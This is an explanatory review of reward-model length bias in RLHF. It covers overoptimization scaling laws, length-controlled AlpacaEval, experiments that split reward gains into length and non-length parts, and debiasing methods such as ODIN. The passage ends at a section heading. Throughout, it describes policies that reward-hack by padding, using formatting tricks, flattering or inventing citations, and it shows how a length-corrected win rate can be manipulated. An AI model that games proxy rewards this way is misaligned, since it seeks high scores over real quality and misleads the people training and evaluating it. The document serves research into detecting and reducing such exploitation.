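# Removing length and other spurious features from reward models

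## Reward models, spurious features and overoptimization

A reward model is a neural network that gives a written response a single score, which estimates how much a person would like it. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score well.

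A reward model's score is a proxy for human judgment. People cannot read every response that training produces, so a network trained on a limited set of human comparisons scores them instead. It learns to reward whatever features tended to accompany approval in those comparisons, and length is the best-known example. Researchers have spent several years trying to remove the influence of length, formatting and similar features from reward models. Their results bear on how much of the harm from optimizing a proxy comes from features that people can identify.

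### Fitting the score to comparisons

A labeller sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a labeller choosing response 1 over response 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp r(x, 1) / [exp r(x, 1) + exp r(x, 2)] = σ(r(x, 1) − r(x, 2)),

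where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, developers often start from the instruction-tuned language model, add a final layer that outputs one number, and train the result to minimize

Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))],

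where w is the response that won, l is the one that lost, and E is the average over the dataset.

This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to that prompt doesn't change it. The label also doesn't show why one response was preferred. If the preferred response was more accurate, longer and full of bullet points, the network can reduce the loss just as well by rewarding bullet points as by rewarding accuracy. More data of the same kind may not fix this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a useless feature can look exactly like a useful one.

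### Optimizing a policy against the score

The standard objective trades reward against distance from the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy (normally the model before this stage), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses that the policy itself writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

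π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The exponential magnifies small reward errors. If the reference policy writes two equally good responses equally often, and the reward model gives the longer one an extra half point, then with β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes the longer one e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the shorter.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for text, because it needs a sum over all possible responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approximates it by trial and error. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that score higher than expected. A separate network, the value model, predicts the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the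 expected score, so a bonus for length has an effect only when the responses in a group differ in length.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. The usual formula for its divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be smaller.

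Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to correct. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation for the optimal policy to express the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the preference loss applies directly to the policy, with the log ratio as an implicit reward. Removing length bias from DPO therefore requires changing its loss or its data.

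### The overoptimization curve

Measuring how optimization affects true quality would take a great many human labels at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

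The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

and under best-of-n it followed d(a − bd), with separately fitted constants. The constant a governs the early gain and b the bend. Setting the derivative of the first curve to zero puts its peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the whole gain has vanished at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The formula fails very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite, but the best-of-n version passed a real test: Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. A KL penalty in PPO brought no more gold reward at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result could depend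 on their training settings.

Overoptimization is the stretch after the peak, where the gold reward falls as the proxy reward keeps rising. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting harder on the proxy would still raise the gold reward, though by less than the proxy reward. For the gold reward to fall, either the noise must have heavier tails or the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

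Later researchers have reused both the curve and the design. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and two related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also studies DPO-type methods, and takes its preference labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the peak gold reward grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%, so collecting more labels is a weak remedy and repairing the reward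 model looks more attractive.

This design cannot detect a length bias that comes from the human labels. If labellers gave too much credit to long answers, a gold model trained on their labels will also score long answers too highly, and a proxy with the same bias will count as accurate. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and real human intent as the main limitation of their work.

### What makes a feature spurious

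A spurious feature is a property of a response that raises the reward model's score but does not change the response's quality when its other properties are held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues formalize the second condition. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and the response's other features. Whether a feature meets this definition depends on which other features are listed and which collection of responses is considered. Length, for example, can be useful in one collection and spurious in another, because a second paragraph may add something to a one-paragraph answer while a tenth page adds nothing to a nine-page one.

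Gao and colleagues used answer length to illustrate two ways a proxy can fail. In the first, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy ends up writing answers so long that this pattern no longer holds. They mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. In the second, length and quality share a cause, such as informativeness, and selecting for length makes answers longer without making them more informative. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), groups verbosity with formatting tricks and flattery as surface traits that are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

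Length is nevertheless a hard case, because longer answers often do contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measured by conditional entropy. They asked GPT-4 for different versions of its answers and had it compare each version with the ordinary answer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Answers made of the same answer pasted three times, which added length but no information, lost more often than they won. Long answers full of unrelated detail lost heavily.

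So this judge did not simply prefer longer responses, but a triple paste is a crude kind of padding, and GPT-4 was both author and judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used subtler pairs, in which one response expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without deserving to win. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored near zero and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter response. When the shorter response was truncated, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

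Some of the correlation between length and reward therefore reflects real quality and some of it is error, in proportions that differ between judges. Under the strict definition, length as a whole may not count as spurious. A method that drives the correlation to zero overcorrects, removing useful signal along with the error, while one that removes too little leaves some error to exploit. Preference data alone are not enough to determine how much of the correlation to remove.

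### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers who debias a reward model often measure whether responses got better by their win rate before a judge model. In AlpacaEval, a common choice, a model answers 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The raw win rate is very easy to change. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model itself, and its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

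Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + instruction term).

Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the fitted weight on length. The tanh flattens out, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. In the concise-or-detailed test, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant by the conventional standard (p = 0.07).

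It is a good repair of a bad metric, and it still has several weaknesses:

- Manipulation remains possible. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, sparing the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's, and the regression blamed the losses on length. The win rate went from 3.7% uncorrected to 25.9%, and a penalty on φ brought it back only to 12.2%. Without any such trick, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a model whose length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% as the researchers varied nothing but the length they asked for.

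- The correction removes earned length too. In a human study by Hu and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, and the length-controlled figure was 35.2%. For answers written to be richer and more relevant, people gave 66.7% and the metric 49.4%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the people judged the answers as they stood and the metric estimates a contest at equal length. But the uncorrected win rate was within about five points of the human figure in both cases.

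- The judge's individual verdicts stay as they were. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) makes this point about AlpacaEval, and the length control now built into a second benchmark, Arena-Hard v2, likewise adjusts only how verdicts add up, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes.

- Length is the only feature under control. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges favoured markdown. Three of them had bias scores between +0.68 and +0.76, larger than any of the length scores, and Llama had +0.40, about the same as its score for length. Two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on a subset of the pairs.

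The last weakness is the most serious here. A policy that pads its answers less but adds headings can raise its length-controlled win rate without writing anything better. Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features, but someone has to identify them first.

### The inference under test

If researchers remove the effect of length from a reward model, and a policy trained against that model still reaches a point where the proxy reward rises while quality falls, the natural conclusion is that the policy was exploiting something other than length.

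The conclusion holds only if the correction removed the reward model's dependence on the feature across the responses that the optimized policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues stress that this dependence varies with the responses used to measure it. A correction fitted to a fixed set of responses can eliminate the dependence within that set but leave much of it in the policy's responses, which are quite different. The measure of quality must also be free of the bias, which neither a gold model nor a length-controlled judge guarantees, and the debiasing itself must not have lowered quality. Even if these conditions hold, there are possible explanations other than an unnamed feature.

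Where these conditions hold, the experiment shows whether length caused the fall in quality and how much of the fall it caused. If the fall disappears once length is removed, length was the whole problem. If the fall only shrinks, the remainder is the unexplained share, which no named feature accounts for.

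## How much of the reward gain comes from longer answers

Before asking what survives the removal of length, it helps to know how much length contributed in the first place. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, produced the estimate that later papers usually cite. They used PPO to train Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of preferences for helpful answers:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
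- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treats the answer with more upvotes as the better one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, all written by a language model. Instructions to be helpful produced the preferred reply, and instructions to be unhelpful produced the other.

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets and a policy against each reward model. Answers grew longer every time, and more than doubled on WebGPT. As a check, they also tried DPO, which lengthened answers on all three datasets, though by less.

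### Splitting the reward gain

Singhal and colleagues separated the reward that a policy gains just by writing more from the rest, which they call non-length reward gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the answers of the starting model and of the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the starting model's average reward from the policy's.
3. Average these differences, giving more weight to buckets that hold more answers. This is the non-length reward gain.
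4. Divide it by the total rise in average reward.

Suppose answers fall into only two buckets, short and long. The starting model's short answers earn a reward of 0 and its long answers earn 1. Training adds 0.05 to the reward in both buckets and raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward starts at 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 and ends at 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.85, a total gain of 0.65. The non-length gain is 0.05, or about 8% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from answers moving into the long bucket.

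The results for the three real datasets were:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The most likely reason for Stack's unusually high non-length share is that the policy had little room to write more. The starting model's answers already averaged 203 tokens, and generation stopped at about 256. The policy seems to have used all of that room, since the researchers mention that Stack policies tended to write without end. Technical questions may also give a reward model more to learn besides length. But if the limit explains even part of the difference, the non-length share depends on the limit as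 well as the reward model, and a higher limit would probably have lowered it.

The WebGPT figure of 2.0% has a different weakness. The trained policy's answers were so much longer than the starting model's that their lengths hardly overlapped, and a bucket with answers from only one model has no difference to measure. The figure therefore depends on a few unusual answers, so the researchers repeated the calculation with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average length down to 120 tokens. The share rose to 15.1%, but the total gain was only 0.20. In both calculations, most of the reward gain on WebGPT came with a shift to longer answers.

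### Length as the only reward

The next experiment threw the reward model away. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with the reward

1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and kept the usual KL penalty. To compare answers they used AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences, in which a panel of 12 prompted OpenAI models picks the better of two answers, on 500 prompts per dataset.

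The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack. Standard PPO won 58%, 63% and 58%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points with 500 prompts, so the learned reward models had no detectable advantage over a token count.

It would be natural to conclude that the judges just liked long answers, but two further comparisons make that unlikely on two of the datasets. One took the longest of eight samples from the starting model. On RLCD these answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of the time, while the length-only policy's answers were shorter, at 98 tokens, and won 64%. WebGPT showed the same pattern, with 48% at 141 tokens against 56% at 118. The other comparison removed the KL penalty from length-only training. On RLCD the answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate dropped to 51%. (On Stack every variant won between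 57% and 59%, so nothing can be told apart there.)

So length-only training must have changed the content of the answers as well as their length. The researchers suspect that repetition incurred a high KL penalty, which left more descriptive writing as the least penalized way to reach the target length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, overstates the result when it cites the experiment as a case where an apparent gain in quality was mostly a gain in length and not in content. The learned reward models did no better than a token count, but the token count, together with the KL penalty, seems to have produced real changes in content.

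On WebGPT, answers averaged 230 tokens with standard PPO and 118 with the length-only policy, but the extra length made no measurable difference to the win rate.

### Trying to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from growing longer, first by changing PPO and then by changing the reward models. They measured win rates against standard PPO, so 50% means the judges rated the two equally good. The starting models, before PPO training, scored 42% on WebGPT and Stack and 37% on RLCD.

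The length penalty added (1 − length/N)σ to the reward, where N was roughly the starting model's average length and σ was a running standard deviation of the reward. An answer of length 2N lost one standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack, the penalty made training fail, and the reward never rose. On RLCD, it cut the average length from 94 tokens to 72, with a win rate of 44%.

Dropping long outputs meant replacing any answer more than 24 tokens over N with another from the same batch, so that PPO never reinforced the long one. With this method, training failed on Stack and RLCD. On WebGPT, the average length fell to 127 tokens, little more than half that of standard PPO, and the win rate was 48%, which is within the noise of standard PPO. Rescaling the rewards did about as well on WebGPT, with a 49% win rate at 128 tokens.

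Every run that trained successfully still ended with longer answers than the starting model's and a lower proxy reward than standard PPO's. The failures might be partly due to the setup, since the researchers report that stricter versions of the constraints were harder to train. Lamparth and colleagues cite a later rerun of the length penalty on newer models, where the judged win rate still fell late in training.

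Changing the reward model's training data had more varied effects. Length balancing groups pairs by the difference in length between their two answers, in bins of 10 tokens, and discards pairs until the longer answer wins half the time in each bin. Random pairing adds 25% more pairs. Each new pair takes the rejected answer to a prompt and labels it as better than the preferred answer to some other prompt. This trains the reward model to favor answers that fit the prompt. It may also work against length, because rejected answers tend to be shorter. RRM, a later method, builds on the same idea of swapping answers between prompts. A third change, truncation, keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

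The first figure in the table is the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. The second is the correlation between reward and length within each prompt, calculated over eight answers.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
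| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing had a different effect on each of three datasets. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length but left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance, and PPO failed to train against that model. On RLCD it lowered accuracy by seven points and hardly changed the correlation, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons against standard PPO. Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the policy won 57% and wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model. So a reward model of this size could learn a better signal than length when the data contained one.

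Random pairing looks like the best of the three changes in the table for the reward model, since it lowered the correlation with length on every dataset without reducing accuracy. The policies trained with it had mixed results, with win rates of 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD. The RLCD policy also wrote longer answers than standard PPO, 112 tokens against 94, even though its reward model had a weaker correlation with length on a fixed sample of answers.

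Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, later repeated length balancing on WebGPT. According to the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, compared with 8.9 in the original experiment. The policy still won only 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers shrank to 125 tokens from the starting model's 198. Balancing also more than doubled the reward model's failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Bu and colleagues found the same overcorrection with ODIN, which gives length a separate output in the reward model.

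### Why balancing did not work

The original data favored longer answers only slightly, with the longer answer winning 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet always picking the longer answer would have given about half of each reward model's advantage over guessing. On WebGPT, for example, this rule is 5.7 points more accurate than guessing, while the reward model is 11.5 points more accurate than guessing.

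To see where the bias came from, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data. For each training pair, they measured the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's after every pass but the first, then averaged these differences. The sign of the average shows whether the model tended to rank the pair correctly, and its size shows how confidently.

For most pairs, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers stayed close to zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer had won in most of those it got confidently wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest share of reward gain that didn't come from longer answers.

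The researchers' explanation is that the labels are hard to predict from content, so the model learns mostly from a small number of easy pairs, and length is what makes those pairs easy. Balancing changes how many pairs favour the longer answer but doesn't make the remaining pairs any easier to learn from. On WebGPT there was apparently little else to learn, so accuracy collapsed. Removing the easy pairs directly didn't help either. On RLCD, this made the model's confidence cluster around zero, much as it had on WebGPT.

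This explanation fits WebGPT better than RLCD. Rewarding length itself doesn't help a reward model fit a balanced dataset, yet the RLCD model still scored longer answers higher. It may have learned to reward something like detail or helpful phrasing. Balancing would not remove such a feature, which would still correlate with length in answers sampled from a policy. The experiments can't show whether this happened, because the researchers balanced only the token count.

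### Reward gained and quality lost

The 2% non-length share is a share of the gain in proxy reward, so it doesn't mean that length accounts for 98% of reward exploitation. Singhal and colleagues had no gold reward, and their judges preferred the standard PPO policies to the starting models on all three datasets, so there was no measured loss of quality to divide between length and other causes.

Even when quality falls, a feature's share of the reward gain may differ from its share of the quality loss. If a policy gains 0.80 in proxy reward by padding its answers and 0.02 by inventing citations, length accounts for 98% of the gain, but the invented citations could easily cause most of the loss in quality.

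The calculation also attributes to length the effect of anything that makes answers longer. If a policy learns to give reasons for its claims, its answers move into longer buckets, and the whole improvement is counted as a length effect. The same happens with bad habits that lengthen answers. *CoLD* (2025) studies process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and attributes their length bias partly to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions. Its correction therefore combines a length penalty with a learned component for style. Sorting answers by token count can't separate a preference for wordy transitions from a preference for length itself, and a correction that removes only the preference for length could leave the preference for wordy transitions in place.

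For these reasons the non-length share is closer to a lower bound on what other features contributed than to an estimate of it.

In one small experiment, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO against a reward model that did not favour longer answers. They had trained it for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer, and its within-prompt correlation with length was about −0.3. The answers did not get longer, but they "started to look strange eventually", which the researchers attributed to other shallow features without measuring the effect.

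### Length bias in newer reward models

All of this evidence comes from 2023 reward models with 7 billion parameters, and the one for WebGPT was right only 61.5% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter model was only slightly more accurate. Reward models have since become much better, and their relation to length has changed.

The relationship between answer length and reward is nonlinear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on human comparisons in which the longer answer won 58% of the time. They then fitted a small network that predicts the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply among short answers, flattened among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly at the end. Lamparth and colleagues put the bend at roughly 100 tokens. A penalty that subtracts the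 same amount for every token would therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

*PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, reports a mild length bias among long answers. Over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, the correlation between reward and length was 0.31, and the preferred answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest answer ranked first for 30.8% of prompts, which the paper takes as a sign that length is not the main factor. That seems reasonable, although chance would give 20%. The answers also averaged around 5,000 characters, a length at which a curve like the one Zhao and colleagues found would already be flat.

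In several recent reward models, the length bias has reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy rewrite of the correct answer, which at 477 words was nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one. The table also gives each model's correlation between reward and length, both pooled over RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, and within prompts, over 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts.

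| Reward model | Picks concise correct answer | Picks wordy correct answer | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

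The older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was wordy. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and the AllenAI model lost 25 points. Fein and colleagues connect this to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The curation seems to have overcorrected, at least in mathematics, where extra words are rarely needed.

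The same four models still have clearly positive pooled correlations, partly because pooling mixes prompts. If questions that call for long answers also tend to get high-scoring answers, reward and length will correlate even when the model's scores don't depend on length within each question. On the AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for them.

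The correlation of 0.10 is far below the within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, though the prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different. If reward and length are jointly normal, the highest-reward answer out of 64 scores about 2.35 standard deviations above average. That answer will be about a quarter of a standard deviation longer than average if the correlation is 0.10, and 1.7 standard deviations longer if it is 0.72.

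Recent training runs also show little growth in length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, and without any length penalty its answers grew from 192 tokens to 204. Training capped answers here too, at 256 tokens, but the policy stayed well below the cap. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports no matching growth in length with FLIP, a method that reconstructs the instruction from the response and rewards a close match to the original. Off-topic padding makes the reconstruction less accurate, which lowers the reward.

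Answers can still start growing longer again when the reward comes from another source. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on GRPO with rubrics, which are checklists that a model uses to grade answers. Items that asked for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Judges who did not see the rubric rated the trained policy's longer answers above the starting model's for completeness, but below them for factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. These results come from a single training run.

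## Training a separate length head and discarding it

Length balancing is meant to keep a reward model from learning about length at all. Another approach lets the model learn about length in a separate part of the network, then discards that part before training the policy. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known method of this kind, gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output in reinforcement learning.

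### A small network that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had already tried the idea with two separate networks in *Loose lips sink ships*. The main expert was an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the bias-only expert had 560 million. The researchers trained the two together on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which contains human comparisons of dialogue replies, and discarded the bias-only expert before PPO.

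The technique is called a product of experts, because it multiplies the experts' probabilities and rescales the result. If the main expert gives the preferred answer a lead of a points and the bias-only expert gives it a lead of b points, the combined probability is σ(a + b), so multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the rewards. The loss on the pair is −log σ(a + b), and it pushes the main expert to widen its lead with a force of

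1 − σ(a + b).

Suppose the main expert still scores both answers in each pair equally (a = 0). If it were trained alone, every pair would give a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with respect to a. If the bias-only expert scores longer answers two points higher, the magnitude falls to 0.12 on pairs where the labeller chose the longer answer and rises to 0.88 where the labeller chose the shorter one. The effect resembles length balancing, except that every pair stays in the data with a weight that changes during training.

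This works only if the bias-only expert learns length and little else. Shen and colleagues did not give it the lengths, but relied on its small size, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input, which obscures what the words mean but not how many there are. There is some evidence that the expert did learn mainly length. A policy trained against it alone wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary PPO, but a separate reward model built on GPT-J scored them lower than the starting model's answers.

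The size of the bias-only expert matters a lot, though. One with 7.1 billion parameters predicted human choices with 66.7% accuracy, almost as well as the main expert's 67.5%, so it must have learned a good deal about real quality too. One with 560 million parameters reached 56.4%. Always picking the longer answer would score about 58% on a subset of the same data, going by Zhao and colleagues' figures.

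The main expert kept much of its length bias. Its correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. With Alpaca, the trained policy's answers were about 15% shorter than those from ordinary PPO, and human raters preferred them 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues say the method may not eliminate length bias completely.

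### Two heads on one network

ODIN replaces the second network with a second output, and tells it explicitly what to learn. A reward model normally turns a response into a long list of internal features, f(x, y), and a final linear layer, or head, combines them into one number. ODIN has two heads on the same features:

r_Q(x, y) = W_Q · f(x, y) for quality, and r_L(x, y) = W_L · f(x, y) for length.

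The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two:

Ranking loss = −E[log σ(r_Q(x, w) + r_L(x, w) − r_Q(x, l) − r_L(x, l))].

As with the two experts, the length head can account for the part of people's choices that length predicts, which leaves less for the quality head to gain by tracking length. But nothing in this loss decides which head does which job. A length loss does that:

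Length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length).

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over each training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's score increases exactly linearly with token count and the quality head's score is uncorrelated with token count. Without the absolute value, the quality head could lower the loss by favouring short answers.

Small batches give noisy correlations, so Chen and colleagues added an orthogonality loss, |W_Q · W_Lᵀ|, which is zero when the two heads' weight vectors point in perpendicular directions. This encourages the network to store length and quality in different directions of its feature space. The total is

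Loss = ranking loss + λ_L × (length loss on preferred answers + length loss on rejected answers) + λ_O × orthogonality loss,

with both λ's set to 1.

Setting W_Q to zero would satisfy the last two terms, because the quality head's scores would have no correlation with length and its weights would be perpendicular to any vector. But the head would give every answer the same score, making it useless as a reward. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues applied weight normalization to both heads before computing the scores and losses. Weight normalization handles the direction of a weight vector separately from its size.

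The extra head adds almost no time to scoring. Bu and colleagues later built a version with three heads that took only 0.75% longer to score an answer than an ordinary reward model.

### Comparing policies at equal length

Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 tuned on conversations users had shared. They trained the reward models on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and used 7,494 prompts for reinforcement learning. They ran both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's value model with the reward for the policy's most likely answer.

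GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of Vicuna, the starting model, on 300 open-ended prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The win score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/comparisons, so 50 means parity with Vicuna. Because GPT-4 may favour long answers, Chen and colleagues plotted each policy's win score against its average answer length and compared methods by their Pareto fronts, the best score each method reached at each length.

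They first tried to improve the trade-off between win score and length by adjusting the reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter but also pulled the win score back toward the starting model's. Tighter limits on how far one PPO update can change the policy gained about 2.5 points. Capping the reward helped at some thresholds. Reusing older samples, which should make exploitation harder, made long answers more likely. The settings interacted, and they found no simple rule for choosing them.

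ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens up, under both algorithms. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens. The comparison favored the ordinary reward model, whose front included runs with capped rewards and with length penalties, and used more computing power. A front built from the best of many noisy scores tends to rise with the number of runs, so ODIN probably won despite a selection effect that favored the ordinary reward model.

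Eight college students then compared ODIN policies with policies of similar average output length trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They preferred ODIN at all three lengths tested (about 220, 238 and 265 tokens), by a margin that grew with length. Each comparison covered only 60 prompts. The guidelines asked raters to value brevity, among other things, but matching the lengths should have limited the effect of that instruction. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the ODIN policies scored about the same as Vicuna, with a gain of around two points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

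So removing length from the reward gave better answers at a given length. This is good evidence that the ordinary reward model's bias toward length had diverted optimization from more useful improvements.

### Zero correlation and remaining dependence

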